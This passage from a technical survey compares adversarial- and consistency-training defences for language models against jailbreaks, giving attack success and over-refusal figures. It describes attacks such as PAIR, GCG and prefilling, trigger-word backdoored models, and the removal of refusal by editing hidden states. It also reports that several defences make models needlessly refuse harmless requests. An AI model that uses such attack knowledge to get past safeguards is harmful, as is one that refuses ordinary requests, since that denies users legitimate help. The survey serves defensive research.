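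The square-root rule does not transfer directly to CAT, which adds no tokens and so gives the developer no suffix length to choose. In Fu and Wang's bound, the developer controls the radius instead, and the error grows in proportion to the attacker's suffix length $M$.

### What the linear models leave out

Both theories describe one attention layer that predicts a single number. A chat model has dozens of nonlinear layers and samples an answer token by token, so an early change can alter everything that follows. The bounds also leave constants unspecified, so no one can use them to calculate a safe radius or suffix length for a real model.

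These theories assume an untargeted attack and include no equivalent of CAT's away loss or utility loss. More importantly, their regression problems have no harmful prompts. The correct behavior is always to answer accurately, so the theories cannot describe a model that refuses harmless requests or predict how much over-refusal a given perturbation radius will cause.

They also keep the task fixed while the attacker alters some of the examples within a limit. PAIR can recast a request as fiction or as a professional question, which changes the whole context of the request. A bound that covers only limited changes to part of a prompt gives no reason to expect protection against such rewording. Measured results also vary most on PAIR, from no improvement on Phi-3-mini to a fall of 77.5 points on Zephyr.

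## Hidden layers, rewritten prompts and hard examples: variants of the method

CAT and CAPO shift the embeddings of a fixed set of harmful prompts and give every prompt equal weight in the loss. Some researchers have since perturbed the model's hidden layers, others have rewritten or replaced the prompts before perturbing them, and one group has given more weight to the prompts on which the model does worst. None of these methods uses the TRADES penalty.

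### Perturbing hidden layers

In a language model, each token's embedding passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds to a running list of numbers for that token, called the residual stream. The values partway through the model are hidden activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturbed these activations instead of the input. If $f$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for the layers after it, latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

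$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The PGD search works as before, except that backpropagation can stop at the chosen layer. If $f$ is just the embedding table, the formula reduces to ordinary training on embedding perturbations.

Casper and colleagues argue that hidden layers represent concepts in a more abstract and compressed form than the input does. Two jailbreaks with no words in common might therefore affect those layers in similar ways, and a search could find the weakness they share without an example of either. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same reason for moving the perturbation deeper into the model. But users can't edit hidden activations, and some perturbed activations couldn't be produced by any prompt. To keep the search away from irrelevant states, Casper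 and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch.

They compared LAT with input or embedding perturbations and with random perturbations of hidden layers. Before each comparison, they implanted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, then trained on clean data to see whether the training removed them. For each method, they plotted robustness against clean performance and measured the area under the curve. On photographs under unfamiliar attacks, LAT's improvement in this area was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, it was only 1.1% greater.

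On Llama 2 7B, LAT removed trojans better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset and worse with another. In some runs, every method strengthened a trojan. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

LAT also requires a choice of layer. The researchers settled on early layers, the third of 24 in the text classifier and the fourth of 32 in Llama 2. They found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. The radius is also hard to interpret, because one neuron's activations may vary far more than another's. Rescaling the distance to allow for this made no clear difference.

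### Aiming the perturbation at a harmful answer

The first form of LAT is untargeted, since its search only makes the right answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, introduced a targeted form and tested it on jailbreaks. Its search looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer $\hat{y}$ most likely:

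$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \hat{y}\big)$$

For jailbreaks, the search also makes the refusal less likely. It changes activations only at the prompt's tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, so they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each within its own radius. The full method also perturbs the embeddings. The training loss has toward and away terms like R2D2's.

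The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B as percentages. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The last attack combines GCG with a long list of compliance examples.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling success | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG success | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
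| Many examples with GCG, success | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

Refusal training without perturbations provided most of the protection against prefilling and GCG, but PAIR succeeded more often after this training than before it. Adding the perturbations lowered PAIR's success rate to 3.3% and reduced the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The true success rates may be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues read the answers and estimated that in some cases most of the successes counted by their automatic judge were false positives.

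This comparison adds embedding and hidden-layer perturbations at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. The experiment on Llama 2 7B separates them by adding hidden-layer perturbations to a model already trained on embedding perturbations, which gave the best average robustness. That model answered 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 94.4% for embedding perturbations alone, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. The two versions needed the same number of forward and backward passes, about nine times as many as refusal training. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many, although in processor hours it took only about 36 times as long as the full method.

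Sheshadri and colleagues also compared targeted with untargeted LAT. The untargeted form did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

They tested the idea behind LAT more directly on five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret trigger word. They trained each model with DPO to prefer harmless answers, with and without hidden-layer perturbations, and did not use the trigger in training. A separate model then scored the safety of the answers. With one of the triggers in the prompt, the score was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after DPO alone and 2.78 after DPO with perturbations. Without the trigger, the scores were 4.13 after DPO alone and 3.92 after DPO with perturbations, so the perturbations did little harm to ordinary answers. The perturbations had evidently exposed the hidden behaviour to training without the trigger. But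 the experiment did not test embedding perturbations, so it does not show that perturbing hidden layers works better.

The researchers manually found a prompt that still worked on the trained Llama 3 model. In it, a supposed history student asks about an improvised weapon's past and then how people make one. *MIXAT* also reports that retraining with the published code did not reproduce the robustness of the released Llama 3 model.

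### Removing the refusal feature

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the PGD search with a calculation. Its method, LATPC, builds on earlier findings that a model's tendency to refuse depends on particular features of its hidden activations, and that jailbreaks often work by removing those features, so the model responds to a disguised harmful prompt as it would to a harmless one.

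At each training step, LATPC takes 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and records the hidden activations at the last token of each. The average difference between the harmful and harmless activations, $\hat{D}$, serves as the refusal feature. A mask $M$ keeps only the dimensions in which this difference varies least from pair to pair. The perturbed activation is

$$\hat{H} = H - \lambda\, M \odot \hat{D}$$

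where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose that in one dimension the differences for three pairs are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and in another they are 5, −3 and 1. The first dimension has a stable difference of 2.0, so LATPC subtracts $2.0\lambda$ from it. The second has an average of 1.0 but varies too much, so LATPC leaves it alone. Training then makes the model refuse harmful prompts despite the subtraction, with a separate loss on ordinary text. (A later passage in the paper describes choosing the most variable dimensions, which contradicts both this procedure and its aim.)

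This requires no gradient steps to find the perturbation, but it trains the model against one kind of change, whereas PGD can search for others. Yi and colleagues varied how many dimensions the mask kept. Attack success fell until the mask kept about 80% and rose beyond that, so restricting the perturbation helped by leaving out the least stable fifth of the dimensions.

LATPC also corrects for over-refusal when the model is in use. For each layer, a linear classifier learns to separate harmless prompts from prompts that only look harmful. If the classifier's probability that the current prompt only looks harmful is above a threshold $P_0$, LATPC moves the activation the shortest distance that lowers the probability to $P_0$. With a threshold of 0.01, a prompt with a probability of 0.88 would have its classifier score lowered from 2.0 to −4.6.

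The training data contains no truly harmful prompts, so the classifier could apply the same correction to one and make the model more likely to comply. Yi and colleagues tested the correction against an adaptive attack that uses random search to optimise a prompt template. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success without correction | With correction | Over-refusal without correction | With correction |
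|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.9 | 13.8 | 52.3 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.7 | 26.4 | 83.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 33.1 |

The correction more than doubled the attack's success rate on Mistral but cut it by 54 percentage points on Llama 3. Most of the Llama 3 model's resistance to this attack therefore came from a step meant to reduce refusals, not from adversarial training. Why the correction had this effect is unclear. The result also did not hold on AdvBench, an older collection of requests, where the adaptive attack succeeded against the same model 63.0% of the time, compared with 13.8% on HarmBench.

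Yi and colleagues compared LATPC with both forms of LAT on Llama 3 8B. PAIR succeeded on 62.4% of requests to the original model, 39.0% after untargeted LAT, 11.3% after targeted LAT and 17.0% after LATPC. In the same order, the models wrongly refused 10.0%, 37.2%, 44.6% and 26.2% of harmless prompts that look harmful. LATPC was therefore slightly less robust than targeted LAT but refused far fewer harmless requests. This advantage may come partly from the data, since LATPC's training and correction both used prompts from the benchmark that measured over-refusal. The 26.2% also conflicts with the 36.2% in the test of the correction. On Qwen2 7B, LATPC reduced PAIR's success rate only from 84.2% to 73.6%.

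### Perturbing rewritten prompts

LAT changes where the perturbation goes but still starts from the original harmful prompts. An attacker who recasts a request as a professional question ends up far from all of them. MixAT, the method that Dékány, Balauca and colleagues propose in *MIXAT*, closes part of this gap by rewriting the prompt and then perturbing the embeddings of the rewritten version. Its allowed set is

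$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\, E(x') + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $R(x)$ contains rewritings of $x$. Another language model writes them using 40 persuasion strategies, a technique called PAP. By default, half of the training batches use rewritten prompts and half use plain ones. The loss has the same toward, away and utility terms as CAT.

Dékány and colleagues also trained one model on rewritten prompts without perturbations, and another, DualAT, by alternating between rewritten prompts without perturbations and plain prompts with perturbations. The table gives results for Zephyr 7B in per cent. "Any attack" is the share of 40 requests on which at least one tested attack succeeded. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones.

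| Training | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Rewritten prompts only | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

CAT left the model open to PAIR, and rewritten prompts alone left it open to GCG. Training on both closed most of each gap. Applying the two changes to the same prompt worked better than alternating between them, although the difference on "any attack" is only three requests. On Llama 3 8B the difference was five requests in the same direction, 37.5% against 25.0%. (The paper's text gives MixAT's figure on Zephyr as 12.5%, one request fewer than its table.)

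MixAT also worked on larger models than those used to test the other methods in this section. On Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, at least one attack succeeded on every request without adversarial training, on 82.5% after CAT and on 7.5% after MixAT. Training on rewritten prompts alone gave this model no protection by this measure. However, the MixAT version answered only 47.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 98.8%. Its MMLU score fell only from 81.1 to 80.7, so MMLU alone would not have revealed the increase in refusals.

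Adversarial examples have to be generated against the current model as it trains. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated them all from the original model before training began, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

MixAT took less time to train than CAT on the same two processors, 4 hours compared with 6 hours 40 minutes, because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Each MixAT step took longer, about 48 seconds compared with 32 for CAT. Adding GCG suffixes lengthened training from about 2 hours to 16 on a single newer processor, even though only a tenth of the examples had them.

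A developer can also adjust the trade-off between robustness and usefulness after training. Dékány and colleagues scaled the LoRA weights by factors from 0 to 1.5. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while those above 1 led to many more refusals.

### Generating new prompts from harmful answers

Rewriting covers more ways of making a request, but only those that the chosen strategies produce. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, starts from the observation that models trained to withstand optimised attacks can still fail when someone rewrites a request in the past tense or another language. A more thorough PGD search would not help, because it only finds worse perturbations around the prompts already in the training set. The average worst-case loss can be low on those prompts but high across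 all the prompts people might write.

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates new prompts by working backwards from harmful answers. An ordinary language model writes an answer to a given prompt, but a diffusion language model learns prompts and answers jointly, so it can also write a prompt to fit a given answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues fixed a harmful answer and generated 1,000 prompts. They tried these on the model they wanted to protect, kept the 16 per behaviour that drew the most harmful answers, and ran CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

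They changed CAT in several ways and gave the CAT baseline the same changes. They replaced the loss on ordinary conversations with an anchor to the original model, removed the cut-offs on the toward and away losses, and set the radius to infinity. With an infinite radius, the search no longer projects the perturbation, and only the number of steps limits it.

A theorem supports the approach. If the worst-case loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most $\eta$ on average in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), then

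$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\eta$$

where each $R$ is an average worst-case loss. With $M = 10$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the two averages differ by at most 1. However, CAT's loss has no upper limit, since it grows without bound as the refusal becomes less likely. Training also uses the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 rather than a random sample, so the theorem does not describe the method as they ran it.

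The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 requests to Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt. Inpainting uses a diffusion model to generate prompts from harmful answers.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
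| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT has by far the lowest rate for any attack, but this advantage comes entirely from inpainting, which generates prompts by the same procedure as DAT's training data. DAT did slightly worse than MixAT against GCG and PAIR. The main comparison also omits the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the work. It therefore shows that earlier methods are highly vulnerable to inpainting prompts and that training on such prompts removes most of this vulnerability, but not that DAT protects against other kinds of unfamiliar prompts.

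The row without embedding perturbations is some of the best evidence that the PGD search matters. With the same generated prompts, adding the search lowered Best-of-N's success rate from 88% to 0% and GCG's from 20% to 8%, but inpainting's rose from 23% to 32%. Generated prompts and perturbations seem to protect against different attacks.

The effectiveness of the generated prompts mattered more than their number. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time against models trained on one prompt per behaviour and 22% against those trained on 16 (the main comparison gives 32% for 16 prompts). When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead, it succeeded 61% of the time, more often than with one effective prompt. On Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model they tested, DAT lowered the rate at which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT.

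### Giving more weight to hard examples

These methods average the losses of the harmful prompts in a batch. If a model handles most of them well, the few on which it still fails have little influence. WARDEN, the method of Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, keeps the perturbations and losses of CAT, CAPO or MixAT and changes only how training combines the losses. Let $P$ give each of the $n$ examples the weight $1/n$, let $Q$ be any other set of weights that add up to one, and let $L_i$ be the loss on example $i$. WARDEN replaces the average with

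$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q \| P) \le r} \Big[ \sum_i Q_i L_i - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \Big]$$

The number $r$ limits how unequal the weights can become, and $\kappa$ adds a charge for inequality that keeps the calculation stable. (The paper writes $r$ as $\varepsilon$, but it has nothing to do with the size of a perturbation.) The best weights have a simple form:

$$Q_i \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda + \kappa}\Big)$$

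Here $\lambda$ is zero or a positive number that enforces the limit $r$. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Equal weights give each one 0.25. The hard example, with a loss of 3, gets a weight of 0.29 if $\lambda + \kappa$ is 10 and 0.71 if the sum is 1. With $r = 0.1$, its weight can be at most about 0.46.

The KL divergence in this formula compares two weightings of the training examples, whereas the one in TRADES compares the model's outputs on a clean and a perturbed prompt. WARDEN is therefore not a smoothness penalty. If all four examples had a loss of 3, WARDEN would keep the weights equal and its divergence would be zero, however much each perturbation had changed the model's output.

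Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested it on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for the version that recalculates $\lambda$ at every step. Attack success is averaged over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, and all figures are in per cent.

| Base method and model | Attack success, equal weights | With WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, equal weights | With WARDEN |
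|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Zephyr | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| CAPO, Mistral | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| CAT, Mistral | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 | 95.0 |
| CAT, Llama 2 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| CAT, Llama 3 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

The clearest gain was for CAPO on Mistral, where attack success fell by more than half and the model still answered nearly all harmless requests. On Zephyr, WARDEN's version of CAPO refused about half of the harmless requests, so it may have learned to refuse more. Another version, which learns $\lambda$ gradually along with the model's weights, reached 0% attack success with CAT on Llama 3 but answered only 65% of harmless requests. The tests did not include PAIR, the attack on which CAT's results vary most.

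The method of choosing $\lambda$ made a large difference on Mistral with CAPO. Attack success was 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9% when the model learned it and 20.6% when it was recalculated during training. The fixed $\lambda$ did worse than equal weights, which gave 44.1%, although it should fall between equal weights and strong reweighting in its effect. Chance differences between training runs may therefore account for several percentage points in these comparisons. The best value of $r$ was about 0.1, and larger values made the model less robust, perhaps because a few examples then dominated the training.

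Anyone implementing WARDEN with CAPO should also check the sign of the loss. The printed formula puts a minus sign before CAPO's squared loss, which would give the most weight to the examples that the model already handles best.

### Perturbing audio

Methods that perturb embeddings or hidden activations train on inputs that no user could submit. A speech model takes in audio, which is already a list of numbers, so PGD can alter the recording itself, and an attacker could play or upload the result. Alexos and colleagues trained on recordings altered in this way, and their larger model gave safe answers under attack more often than it did after ordinary safety training. This defence does not depend on protection carrying over from vectors to text, but training on small changes to the sound does not cover reworded questions.

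### Which results are comparable

Scores from different papers are not interchangeable, even for the same model. Llama 3 8B without a defence scores 98.0% on XSTest in the MixAT paper and 66.0% in the DAT paper. GCG succeeded against MixAT's version of Zephyr on 12.5% of requests in the MixAT paper, but on none when Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested the released model.

Results in the table that share a letter come from the same test and can be compared. Test A measures PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 8B, and test B measures the share of requests to Llama 3 8B on which any attack succeeded. In both, the arrows run from the original model to the trained one. Test C measures the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral 7B, with arrows from CAPO with equal weights to WARDEN. Test D measures the share of safe answers from a speech model under attack, with arrows from ordinary safety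 training to adversarial training. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Method | What the method perturbs | Training loss | Largest model tested | Main result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | Hidden activations | Loss on the right answer | 8 | 62.4% → 39.0% | A |
| Targeted LAT | Hidden activations, with or without embeddings | Toward, away and a loss on harmless prompts | 14 | 62.4% → 11.3% | A |
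| LATPC | Stable dimensions of hidden activations | Loss on refusals and on ordinary text | 8 | 62.4% → 17.0% | A |
| MixAT with GCG | Embeddings of rewritten prompts and suffixes | Toward, away and utility | 14 (32 without GCG) | 100% → 77% | B |
| DAT | Embeddings of generated prompts | Toward, away and an anchor | 14 | 100% → 36% | B |
| WARDEN with CAPO | Embeddings | CAPO's loss with unequal weights | 7 (8 with CAT or MixAT) | 44.1% → 20.6% | C |
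| Speech-model training | Audio | Cross-entropy on refusals and helpful answers | Larger of two speech models | 48.5% → 71.2% | D |

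## Training for the same answer to clean and altered prompts

MixAT and DAT combine new wordings of a request with a gradient search. Consistency training uses only the new wordings. A developer pairs a clean prompt with an altered version, such as a harmful request and the same request inside a role-play, and trains the model to respond the same way to both. This applies the idea behind the TRADES penalty to alterations that a user could type.

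Consistency training has two main versions. Chua and colleagues proposed bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024 to make models less easily swayed by hints in a question. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues added activation consistency training (ACT) and tested both methods against jailbreaks.

| | TRADES | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
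| What should stay the same | Output probabilities | The written answer | Hidden states at shared tokens |
| Who or what chooses the alteration | A gradient search | People or another model | People or another model |
| When | Afresh for each batch | Before training | Before training |
| Limit on the alteration | Radius ε | None | None |
| Clean side | Changes during training | Frozen | Frozen |

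Consistency training takes much less computation than a method with an inner search because it does not adapt the altered prompts to the model during training. But the model may learn to resist only the kinds of alteration in the training set. In the MixAT experiments, preparing all the adversarial examples in advance at least doubled the share of requests on which some attack succeeded.

### The BCT loss

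Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the altered one and $\theta_0$ the model's weights before training. The original model writes an answer $y$ to the clean prompt, and BCT fine-tunes the model to give that answer to the altered prompt:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy, but it is closely related to the TRADES penalty. Averaged over the answers that the original model might write, it equals

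$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big) + \text{the entropy of } p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The entropy does not depend on the weights being trained, so minimising the BCT loss also minimises the clean-first KL divergence between the distributions over whole answers. For example, if the original model refuses the clean prompt with probability 0.95 and the current model refuses the altered one with probability 0.60, the average BCT loss is 0.531 nats, the sum of a divergence of 0.333 and an entropy of 0.198.

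The equality holds only if the developer samples answers at the model's own probabilities. If the developer always takes the most probable token instead, the target in this example is always a refusal, and training pushes the probability of refusing the altered prompt towards 1 rather than 0.95.

### The ACT loss

ACT compares hidden states, another name for hidden activations. If $h_\theta(x)_{l,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and token position $t$, the loss is

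$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \underset{l,\,t}{\text{average}} \; \big\| h_\theta(x')_{l,t} - h_{\theta_0}(x)_{l,t} \big\|_2^2$$

For example, if a hidden state with only two numbers is $(1.0, 2.0)$ on the clean prompt and $(1.5, 1.0)$ on the altered one, the squared distance is $0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25$. Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden states, while ACT trains them to match across the two prompts. ACT needs only the prompts, without a written answer.

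Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching hidden states would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and overwrote its hidden states with those from the clean version of each question. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time when they overwrote every layer, 65% when they overwrote one layer and 49% when they changed nothing. They therefore applied the loss to all layers.

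### Why the clean side is frozen

Neither loss contains a correct label, so if the clean side could change, training could reduce the loss by moving the clean response towards the jailbroken one. With ACT, training could reach a loss of zero by giving every prompt the same hidden states, which would make the model useless. TRADES can let both sides change because its clean loss counteracts this drift.

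### Why ACT matches only some positions

Irpan and colleagues first tried to match hidden states at every token position, but training diverged. They do not explain why, but a likely cause is that most positions have no true counterpart in the other prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2?" and the altered one puts "A maths expert usually answers B" in front of it. Matching them by position would train the model to represent "expert" as it represents some unrelated token, or padding. A hidden state mostly carries information about its own token and the text before it, so satisfying this loss would damage the model's ability to process text.

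ACT solves the problem by matching only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. In the example, this run is the question. Because its tokens are the same in both prompts, any difference in their hidden states comes from the added text. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, however, the shared run may consist only of the tokens that close the user's message, which leaves ACT far fewer tokens to match.

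### Results on Gemma and Gemini

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and altered them by adding role-play, prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests around the harmful one. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request and answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model from Google, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

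The table gives percentages for the original model, ACT and BCT, in that order. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain jailbreak attempts, including some kinds used in training. The XSTest and WildJailbreak prompts used here are harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | ClearHarm, attack success | WildguardTest, attack success | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
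| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 39.2 / 21.9 / 16.8 | 69.8 / 69.8 / 67.4 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 44.4 / 24.6 / 17.4 | 74.4 / 75.6 / 72.1 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 51.4 / 43.2 / 20.3 | 89.5 / 89.5 / 86.0 | 98.1 / 100 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 55.5 / 38.7 / 18.4 | 93.0 / 94.2 / 93.0 | 97.1 / 100 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 47.2 / 24.0 / 8.4 | 89.5 / 81.4 / 77.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

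BCT reduced jailbreaks more than ACT on every model in both tests. It also caused more needless refusals, especially in Gemini, which answered nearly all the harmless WildJailbreak requests before BCT but refused about a quarter afterward. ACT had little effect on harmless requests in the Gemma models. Gemini's XSTest score fell by eight points after ACT, which is only about seven of the test's 86 requests.

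Part of the helpfulness lost with BCT may be avoidable. The training data contained no harmless prompts, which developers normally add to prevent over-refusal, and some other BCT runs on Gemini lost less helpfulness but also gained less safety. Combining the two methods did not help. Averaged over the two attack tests, Gemini's attack success rate was 5.7% with BCT alone and 6.6% with both.

Irpan and colleagues also tested whether the training answers have to come from the model itself by fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals written by its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Compared with BCT, this raised the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 2.9% to 11.2%, but it also raised the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests the model answered from 73.1% to 87.5%. The older model's answers were therefore not clearly worse for training.

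The choice mattered far more for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The clean prompt was a multiple-choice question, and the altered one added the user's preference for an incorrect option. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, lowered Gemini's MMLU score from 90.3 to 66.4, while BCT left it at 89.1.

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's suggestion on 67.8% of questions before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT, and its MMLU score rose slightly with both. Gemini already resisted 86.0% of suggestions and improved only to 86.7% with ACT and 89.2% with BCT.

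### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The jailbreaks in these tests were written without knowledge of the trained models. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a separate attacker against each defended model. They studied five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

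Each model trained on about 100 pairs of harmful requests and PAIR-style rewrites, plus 100 ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. On the ordinary instructions, the loss kept the model close to the original model. The rewrites usually shared no text with the original requests, so ACT matched only about six tokens, those that end the user's message and open the model's turn.

The attacker was a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 15 requests with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompts that drew harmful answers from the defended model. They then tested it on those 15 requests and 85 new ones, making 40 attempts at each, and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table again gives percentages for the original model, ACT and BCT.

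| Model | One fixed rewrite per request | Adaptive attacker | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5 |

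ACT did better than BCT against the adaptive attacker on four models and equally well on the fifth. This reverses the order that Irpan and colleagues found, and so does the cost. ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points and BCT by 0.4 to 2.4. (The paper's text describes ACT as uniformly better against fixed rewrites too, but its table favours BCT on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning.)

ACT's lowest figures may not mean near-complete protection. After BCT, a single fixed rewrite broke Qwen3-1.7B on 51% of requests, while the trained attacker broke it on only 36% with 40 attempts per request, so the attacker had evidently not found the best available prompts. An attacker that learns from its successes also learns little from a model that almost never complies. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who can use the defended model's gradients, as GCG does. Some of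 the resistance could also come from over-refusal, which MMLU does not measure.

In the same paper, ACT held up much less well against prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections in one benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time after ACT and 2.5% after BCT, but an adaptive attacker with eight tries per example succeeded on 59.3% of examples after ACT and 94.4% after BCT. A low success rate against fixed attacks can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

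### Why ACT may suit reasoning models

Shah and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from where each loss is applied. BCT trains on the whole chain of thought, so the model may learn to refuse only as the conclusion of safe reasoning. ACT trains on the last tokens before the reasoning starts. To test this explanation, they replaced each defended model's reasoning with pro-compliance reasoning from the undefended model, then let the defended model write its answer. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas BCT models complied on most of the five.

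They also found that much of ACT's effect on Qwen3-8B lies along a single direction in its hidden states. Adding this direction to the original model made it refuse every jailbreak at the strongest setting, along with about 21% of harmless prompts. At half that strength, it refused 61% of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. Subtracting the direction at full strength from the ACT model cut its refusal rate to about 1%, so someone able to edit the model's hidden states could remove the defence. The effect was clear in both Qwen models but only partial in the other three.

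Having few tokens to match cannot alone explain ACT's weaker results on Gemma and Gemini, since six were enough here. The two studies also differ in their models, training pairs, trainable weights and use of harmless data.

### Matching other parts of the model

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues tried matching each of these between clean and altered prompts in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). Attention consistency training uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. MLP consistency training compares the values inside the feed-forward step by the angle between them.

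Attention matching reduced jailbreaks the most on average across five models, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. Both new methods reduced sycophancy more than BCT did when tested on biases absent from training. Training with one of the methods that match internal values also tended to lower the losses of the others, while BCT shifted the hidden states in a different direction. The internal methods therefore appear to be variants of one intervention.

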